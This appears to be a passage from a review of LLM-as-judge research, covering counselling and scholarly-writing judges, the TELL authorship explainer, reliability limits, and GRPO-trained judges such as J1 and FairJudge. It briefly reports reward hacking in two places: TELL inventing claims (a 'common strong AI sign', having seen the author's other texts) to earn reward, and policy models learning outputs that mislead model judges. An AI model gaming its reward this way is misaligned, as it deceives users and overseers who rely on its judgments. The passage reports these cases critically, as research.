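Each judge's scores were mostly consistent across the three runs. The ICC was 0.84 to 0.96 for partnership, empathy and drawing out reasons for change, but fell as low as 0.33 for responding to reasons against change. Consistent scores were not necessarily close to the panel's. Averaged over the five measures, Claude Opus 4.8's scores differed from the panel's by 0.60 points, Fable 5's by 0.76, GPT-5.5's by 1.04 and Gemini's by 1.21.

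All four judges overrated the sessions' overall quality. The table shows the average overall scores for three kinds of AI counsellor. The structured prompt told the model to reflect the client's words back twice before asking each question.

| Scored by | GPT-4 Turbo, basic prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
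| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

The judges can rank prompts wrongly as well as mark generously. The experts clearly preferred GPT-4 Turbo with the structured prompt to the same model with the basic one, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 ranked them the other way round. A developer who relied on either judge's overall score would have chosen the worse prompt.

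The judges did better on the narrower question of partnership. All four scored the structured prompt higher, and Claude Opus 4.8's averages of 2.00 and 3.19 were close to the experts' 2.09 and 3.20. In their written reasons, the judges often praised a respectful tone, clear structure and quick planning, while the experts complained of shallow emotional reflection. Such differences are a good reason to check a judge on each criterion separately. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a medical comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

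### Scholarly writing

Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Expert Preference-based Evaluation of Automated Related Work Generation*, built GREP, a system that judges the related-work section of a research paper, which describes earlier studies and explains what the new one adds. GREP divides the evaluation into small questions based on separate criteria. To check whether citations are faithful, a general model reads each citing sentence alongside the abstract and introduction of the cited paper, then decides whether the paper supports the sentence. The prompt includes worked examples of good and bad citations.

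Sixteen senior doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers tested the system, ten in language processing and six in computer vision. Each worked with two models for three rounds, giving feedback and choosing the better draft on each criterion, for a total of 48 choices per criterion. The table shows how often each evaluator made the same choice as the expert. "Positioning" means explaining how the new paper differs from earlier work.

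| Evaluator | Faithfulness, language | Positioning, language | Faithfulness, vision | Positioning, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator (trained pairwise judge) | 53% | 63% | 44% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-GRM (trained judge) | 66% | 63% | 67% | 50% |
| GREP with open models | 66% | 66% | 67% | 72% |
| GREP with GPT-4o and o3-mini | 78% | 75% | 72% | 72% |

The 70-billion-parameter Self-Taught Evaluator did little better than guessing on faithfulness. With about 30 choices in language processing, each figure has a standard error of 8 or 9 points. The 25-point gap between this evaluator and the best version of GREP is therefore probably real. Şahinuç and colleagues write that both versions of GREP clearly outperform the trained judges in language processing, but the open version only tied with DeepSeek-GRM on faithfulness.

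The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separate criteria, because GREP also had worked examples and used different models. A fairer test would run GPT-4o on the same drafts twice, once with GREP's questions and once as an ordinary pairwise judge. It is also unknown how close 78% is to the best possible result, because each expert's feedback shaped their own drafts and no two experts compared the same pair. Asking a second expert to choose between the saved drafts would show how often experts agree with each other.

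### TELL: explanations that model judges prefer

Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, trained a model to mark passages in a text and explain why each suggests a human or an AI author. Some of its training data came from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), in which five people who often used language models for writing labelled 300 articles and explained their decisions. Their expertise came from practice rather than a profession, but their majority verdict was wrong on only one article.

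For 100 of these articles, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 turned the longer comments into marked passages with reasons, which produced 316 training examples. The experts hadn't marked any passages, so the teacher models chose them. A second stage of training rewarded explanations that another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, judged credible.

Creo and Ranganath then tested TELL on the other 200 articles. Five model judges ranked TELL's explanation of each article against the five experts' comments by how convincing they were. TELL won 72.3% of its pairings with the experts, ranging from 66.3% to 78.3% depending on the judge. One judge was TELL's own base model, and another, GPT-5.4 mini, was from the same model family as the teachers. The other three judges averaged 69.7%, so these connections explain little of the result.

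The treatment of the experts' comments is a bigger problem. To keep the judges from favouring an AI-like style, a model first rewrote the comments to resemble TELL's. In the published example, this changed the meaning of at least two of the five:

- One expert noted that the article's professors are not called doctors. The rewritten comment refers to "instructors", and the judge ranked it last, partly because the article mentions no instructors.
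- Another expert pointed to the phrase "researchers don't agree on" as a sign of a human author. The rewritten comment claims that the article avoids this phrase.

Even if the comments were accurate, the judges would measure how convincing an explanation is to a model. During training, TELL learned to add that something was "a very common strong AI sign", which raised its reward without adding evidence. It also claimed to have seen the author's other texts. Creo and Ranganath changed the reward prompt to discourage this, but the episode shows that an explanation can persuade a model without being true.

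Using better judges, or more of them, would not settle whether TELL's explanations are better than experts'. If a judge prefers TELL's explanation, either that explanation is better or the judge missed something the expert noticed, and the verdict can't show which. A panel of judges may all miss the same thing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), for example, all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

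TELL is meant to help people such as teachers decide who wrote a text, so the best test is whether it does. Researchers could give readers a text with TELL's explanation, an expert's explanation or no explanation, and count how many decide correctly. The test should include cases where the explanation is wrong, since a persuasive error could do more harm than no explanation. Creo and Ranganath acknowledge the need for human evaluation but didn't have the budget for it.

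### The limit set by disagreement

Imagine a perfect judge that always gives the score an unlimited panel of experts would reach on average. It would still disagree with individual experts. Let r be the ICC of a single expert and k the number of experts in the panel. If the experts' errors are independent, the reliability of the panel's average is

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

and the perfect judge's correlation with that average is roughly √R. With r at 0.25, as for most of the counselling measures, the judge would reach 0.50 with one expert and 0.87 with the average of nine. With r at 0.03, it would reach only 0.17 and 0.47. A low correlation on that measure therefore says little about the judge.

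Kiuchi and colleagues report a reliability of 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel's average on the four better measures. These values are calculated for 15 experts, but a typical session had nine ratings, which lowers the range to about 0.69 to 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues caution that their figures don't directly describe the averages used in the study.

A judge can agree with doctors more often than they agree with one another, although the MedJUDGE review calls agreement between doctors a performance ceiling. Suppose two doctors each reach the right pass-or-fail verdict with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 77% of the time, a is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match each doctor about 87% of the time. A judge that matches doctors more than 77% of the time can therefore still be making mistakes.

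These calculations assume that there is a right answer and that experts miss it at random, which isn't always true. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out that schools of therapy differ on what counts as helpful communication. Even for psychiatric diagnoses, field trials found kappas between clinicians of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the condition.

### What an average hides

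Suppose four counselling experts score two replies to a client who is unhappy at work.

| Reply | Expert scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "Why not speak to your manager tomorrow?" | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3 |
| "So work has been difficult lately." | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

Two experts like the first reply because it offers a practical step, but the other two think it gives advice too early. All four find the second reply acceptable but shallow.

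If a developer averages the scores before converting them into training items, both replies get the answer "3". A teacher model asked to explain the first reply's score might then call the reply adequate but unremarkable, which none of the experts believes. The judge also can't learn from these items that experts disagree about advice.

When experts disagree, converting each expert's view into separate questions preserves the disagreement, as AesExpert's method did for critiques of image aesthetics. The resulting questions and answers still contradict one another unless the questions include the reason for the disagreement. For example, "Does this reply offer a practical step?" and "Does it give advice before exploring the client's feelings?" can both be answered "yes" for the same reply without contradiction.

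Averaging is still useful when experts make random slips. To find out whether a disagreement comes from slips or from different standards, developers can ask the same experts to score the replies again some weeks later. If the experts who gave 5s and 1s give them again, they hold different standards, which an average would hide.

### One judge or one expert?

There is a reasonable case for preferring a model's verdict to a single expert's. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models and a second human panel rescored cases that expert panels had already scored. For quality of reasoning, the jury's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.44 for the second panel's. The second panel rescored only 30 cases, so its correlation has a standard error of about 0.15, but one would expect this result if averaging several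 models' scores removes some of their random errors.

Comparing a counselling judge's ICC of 0.9 with the experts' 0.25 is less fair, because the 0.9 measures how well a judge agrees with itself, while the 0.25 measures how well different people agree with each other. A fairer comparison would have the same expert score a session twice, or would compare different judges. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compares 880 language-model raters that screened the same interviews for depression. Two raters picked at random disagreed 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Among the 75 raters that met minimum standards on three measures of accuracy, the figure was 12%.

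Whether a judge is closer to the panel's average than a single expert depends on its bias and its random error. If b is the average amount by which it scores too high or too low, and s is the standard deviation of its remaining errors, its typical distance from the panel's average is √(b² + s²). For drawing out reasons for change, Claude Opus 4.8's bias was −0.08, and its published confidence interval implies an s of about 0.3. A single expert was typically about 0.8 points from the panel's average, so Claude was closer. For overall quality, Claude was consistent, but its bias of 1.17 put it further from the panel's average than a single expert, who was typically about 0.7 points away.

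Claude's bias varied between groups of sessions, so developers can't correct it by subtracting the same amount from every score. Claude overrated sessions that used the basic prompt by 1.64 points and sessions that used GPT-4 Turbo with the structured prompt by 0.75. Subtracting 1.17 from every score would leave the first group almost half a point too high and the second almost half a point too low.

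## Judges trained by reward instead of imitation

Most fine-tuned judges up to 2024 learned by imitation, in which training raised the probability of each word in a teacher's judgments. Since 2025, many developers have instead let the judge write its own reasoning and rewarded it when its verdict matched a label. The judge then doesn't need to reproduce a teacher's wording, but someone still has to know which verdict is right, and experts in fields such as counselling often disagree about that.

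FARE's developers had already trained a judge on critiques it wrote itself, keeping only those with correct verdicts. With reward training, a judge also learns from its wrong judgments.

### J1: pairs with a known better answer

At Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, built 22,000 training pairs without human labels. A later version of *J1* appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The pairs come from two sources:

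- For 5,000 mathematics problems with known answers, the worse answer is a model's solution that reaches the wrong result.
- For 17,000 requests that people had typed to a chatbot, a model altered the request and answered the altered version. That answer became the worse one. If the request is for a packing list for Norway in winter, for example, the worse answer might be a good list for Norway in summer.

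A program can check the mathematics labels. The other labels, about three quarters of the total, rest on the assumption that an answer to a different request is worse. That is usually true, but these pairs mainly teach a judge to notice whether an answer fits the request, and teach it little about which of two suitable answers people would prefer.

### The rewards and the update

Training repeats four steps:

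1. The judge reads a request and two answers, and writes several judgments, each with its own reasoning and verdict.
2. A judgment earns 1 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The judge also sees the pair in the opposite order. A consistency reward pays 1 only if the verdict is right both ways. A judge that always named the first answer would average 0.5 on the first reward but earn nothing here.
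4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares the judgments of the same pair and updates the model.

GRPO gives each judgment an advantage, A:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the judgment's reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the judge writes five judgments and two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so r̄ is 0.4 and s is 0.49. The right judgments get an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong ones −0.82. The update makes the tokens in the right judgments more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable, but it limits each change. With a limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen from 0.50 to 0.60, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective in that round.

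If all five judgments are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, so when GRPO reinforces a correct verdict, it also reinforces any mistaken reasons given for it.

Whitehouse and colleagues used the same pairs to train a judge that scores one answer at a time, from 0 to 10. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the better answer the higher score, so the training data doesn't need to include scores.

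### J1 against other judges

The table gives accuracy on two tests and the average over five. JudgeBench counts a verdict only if it is right in both orders.

| Judge | Training as a judge | Five-test average | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.3 | 69.5 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled 8B | None, but imitated R1's reasoning | 54.7 | 73.7 | 30.5 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | DPO | 56.2 | 83.0 | 30.2 |
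| J1 8B | Reward | 61.9 | 85.7 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 64.3 | 85.4 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | DPO | 73.2 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| J1 70B | Reward | 75.0 | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 77.3 | 90.9 | 70.8 |
| J1 32B | Reward | 80.8 | 93.6 | 71.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | None | 77.4 | 86.4 | 75.7 |

EvalPlanner is the most useful comparison for J1 because several of the same researchers trained it on the same kind of pairs. EvalPlanner used DPO, which works from judgments collected in advance, while J1 used GRPO, in which the current judge writes new ones at every step. J1 leads EvalPlanner by 5.7 points at 8 billion parameters but only 1.8 at 70 billion. The comparison with the distilled model is weaker evidence about imitation because that model copied R1's general reasoning, not its judgments. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on a teacher's written judgments of J1's pairs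 and another copy by reward.

The choice of base model mattered more than the judge training. Qwen3-32B, which already reasons before it answers, beat J1 70B without any judge training. J1 32B beat o3, a leading model in early 2025, on average, but o3 did better on JudgeBench, and GPT-5 later beat o3 there. The team chose its final models by their RewardBench accuracy, so the RewardBench results slightly favour J1.

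The consistency reward didn't remove position bias. On PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, J1 70B changed its verdict on 21.9% of the pairs when the answers were swapped. The version that scores each answer separately can't have position bias. It was right on 65.0% of the pairs, compared with 61.2% for the pairwise version when it had to be right in both orders, but it gave ties on 13.7%.

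Training J1 32B on scores and comparisons together improved its accuracy on both, from 69.3% to 70.6% for separate scores and from 65.2% to 67.0% for comparisons in both orders. Joint training had made Prometheus 2 worse at scoring. The wording of Prometheus 2's feedback may have been the cause, since J1's reward ignores wording. But model size could also explain the difference, because J1 32B is much larger than the smaller Prometheus 2 model, which had the greatest loss.

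### FairJudge: one set of labels for scores and comparisons

Yang, Feng and colleagues (*FairJudge*, 2026) tried to stop judges from contradicting themselves. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave two rewritten sentences 6 and 8 when it scored them separately, but called them a tie when it compared them.

The team began with JudgeLM's 100,000 examples, removed those in which both answers were poor, and selected about 7,900 that covered many topics. Hard pairs rose from 6% of the data to 17%. The team added a rubric and written reasoning to the examples, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL, in three stages:

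1. Instruction tuning taught it to judge by a rubric.
2. DPO used inputs with a changed order, length or format. The preferred judgment came from a stronger teacher, and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one.
3. GRPO rewarded scores and comparisons that matched the same reference scores.

Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 6. Choosing the first answer earns the full reward of 2. Giving the first answer a 7 earns 1, and giving it a 6 or less earns nothing. The published reward formula doesn't check whether the judge's scores agree with its choice of answer. It pushes both towards the same labels, so any gain in consistency is indirect. Those labels derive from GPT-4's scores in JudgeLM, so FairJudge can still learn GPT-4's mistakes.

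On FairJudge's own test, the judge's scores agreed with its comparisons on 65.5% of items, up from 60.6% for the base model, but it still contradicted itself on about a third. Yang and colleagues don't give the agreement rate for a version without GRPO, so the gain could come from any of the three training stages.

On PandaLM's human-labelled test, agreement rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Leaving out GRPO reduced it to 74.5%, and leaving out DPO, the stage meant to remove bias, reduced it to 75.7%. Yang and colleagues say that FairJudge reduces bias, but none of their tables measures the effect of answer order or length. Showing the judge each test pair in both orders, with and without the DPO stage, would measure the effect of order.

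### The teacher's influence after reward training

Reward training often begins with a short period of imitation, in which the model learns what a judgment looks like. *Think-J* (Huang, He and Zhou, 2026), for instance, started with a small amount of curated data before moving to rewards.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (March 2026) tests how much this start matters. Its researchers had GPT-4o write bad answers made to look good by features such as a false citation or a confident tone. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs containing these answers, varying the start but keeping the GRPO stage the same. Each teacher's start used only about 100 reasoning examples per type of bias.

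The main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the researchers add a misleading feature to a pair, so lower is better.

| Start before GRPO | Correct verdicts lost | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no GRPO | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% |
| None | 12.7% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Labels alone | 14.3% | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.1% | 80.7% | 40.6% |
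| Reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1% | 78.5% | 42.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-4o | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% |

Most of the improvement came from GRPO, since imitating GPT-4o's reasoning alone left the loss at 26.4%. The choice of teacher still affected the results after GRPO. The judge first trained on GPT-4o's reasoning was the most robust, while the one first trained on Gemini's did best on RewardBench but worst of the trained judges on JudgeBench.

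The evidence is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that teacher reasoning consistently helps. Gemini's reasoning did no better than labels alone on the main measure (the standard error is about 0.6 points), and GRPO without a warm start beat both. GPT-4o also wrote the misleading answers in the training data, which may have suited its reasoning to that data particularly well. Using another model to write those answers would test this.

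The trained judge may also have overcorrected. Misleading features lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4% but raised the trained judge's accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%. A judge that ignored them would have stayed near 72%. In the training data these features always favoured the worse answer, so the judge could learn to treat a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. The main measure can't detect this because it counts only verdicts that turn wrong. Adding the same features to the better answers would show whether the judge has overcorrected.

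Raising the ratio of misleading to ordinary pairs in the training data from 1:4 to 1:1 left robustness about the same but lowered accuracy on RMB, a general test of preferences, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also found that judges benefit from a teacher's reasoning. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard and trained small Qwen3 judges to match its scores. Judges trained by GRPO alone were less useful than those that had first imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. After that imitation, GRPO mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%. Part of the advantage of imitation comes from the evaluation, which used scores from the same model whose reasoning the judges had copied.

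### Where the labels come from

A judge that writes its own reasoning never trains on a teacher's written feedback, so it can't pick up the teacher's preferences from that feedback. But the reward still passes on any preference or error in the labels. If GPT-4 wrongly chose the more polished answer, the judge is rewarded for choosing it too.

J1's results show how much depends on checkable labels. One of its tests, PPE, has one half with checkable answers and another with people's votes on chatbot answers. Whitehouse and colleagues report the average of the two halves, from which the results on human votes can be calculated.

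| Judge | Checkable answers, before and after | Human votes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| J1 8B | 54.7%, 59.2% | 56.5%, 60.3% |
| J1 70B | 65.7%, 72.9% | 65.9%, 66.3% |
| J1 32B | 66.5%, 76.8% | 66.5%, 66.8% |

The two larger judges improved by 7 and 10 points on checkable answers but by less than half a point on human votes, which is within the sampling error. J1's training pairs may contain too little about taste, or voters may disagree so much that no judge could score much above 67%. Having several people vote on the same pairs would show how much judges could still improve.

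Rewards don't solve the problem of rare failures either. Under a simple reward for correct verdicts, the judge of school test questions could still average 0.93 by passing everything. GRPO makes this hard to correct. If the judge marks a bad item as "fail" only 5% of the time and writes five judgments, there is a 77% chance that all five verdicts will be "pass". In that case, they all get zero reward, and the judge learns nothing from the item. Developers would still need to balance the data or start with a judge that sometimes fails bad work.

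### Do accurate judges train better models?

A judge's usefulness for rewarding other models during training may depend on more than its accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuned judges that reasoned before scoring were only slightly better on a fixed test than those that scored immediately. The difference was much larger when the judges were used to train other models. Models trained with judges that scored immediately earned rising rewards from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Models trained with the reasoning judges received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but largely because they learned to produce outputs that mislead model judges.

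In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues examined the question with general judges. They trained two small models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge giving rewards. Each question had its own list of criteria. For each criterion, the judge answered true or false in one version and gave a rating from 0 to 10 in the other.

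Ratings produced a better model than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, a result that chance alone would match or beat 23% of the time. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than the verdicts in all four settings the team checked with that judge.

A likely explanation is that GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question, and true-or-false verdicts often give several answers the same total. If six of eight answers get 0.8 and the others get 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Ratings produced fewer ties in every setting, and a slightly wrong rating can still show which of two answers is better.

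In another comparison, lower accuracy did go with worse training results. When the judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of separately, it became less accurate in 7 of 8 settings, and the models it trained did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable first check on a judge, but a developer training a model should also count ties and try the judge in a short training run.

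The same kind of judge can improve answers without any training. When it chose the best of four answers, the average score rose by 7.8 points over a single answer, and when it chose from 40, the score rose by 17.2. The judge was less reliable when it guided an answer that the model was still writing. On science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 without help and 40.5 when gpt-oss-20b chose among four continuations at each step.

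No people took part in these measurements. Three models voted on the correct verdicts, and gpt-oss-120b graded the final answers using criteria that the judges had also seen. Some of the gains may therefore reflect a better fit to the criteria more than better answers. Doctors who haven't seen the criteria could test this by comparing medical answers from the models trained with ratings with those from the models trained with true-or-false verdicts.
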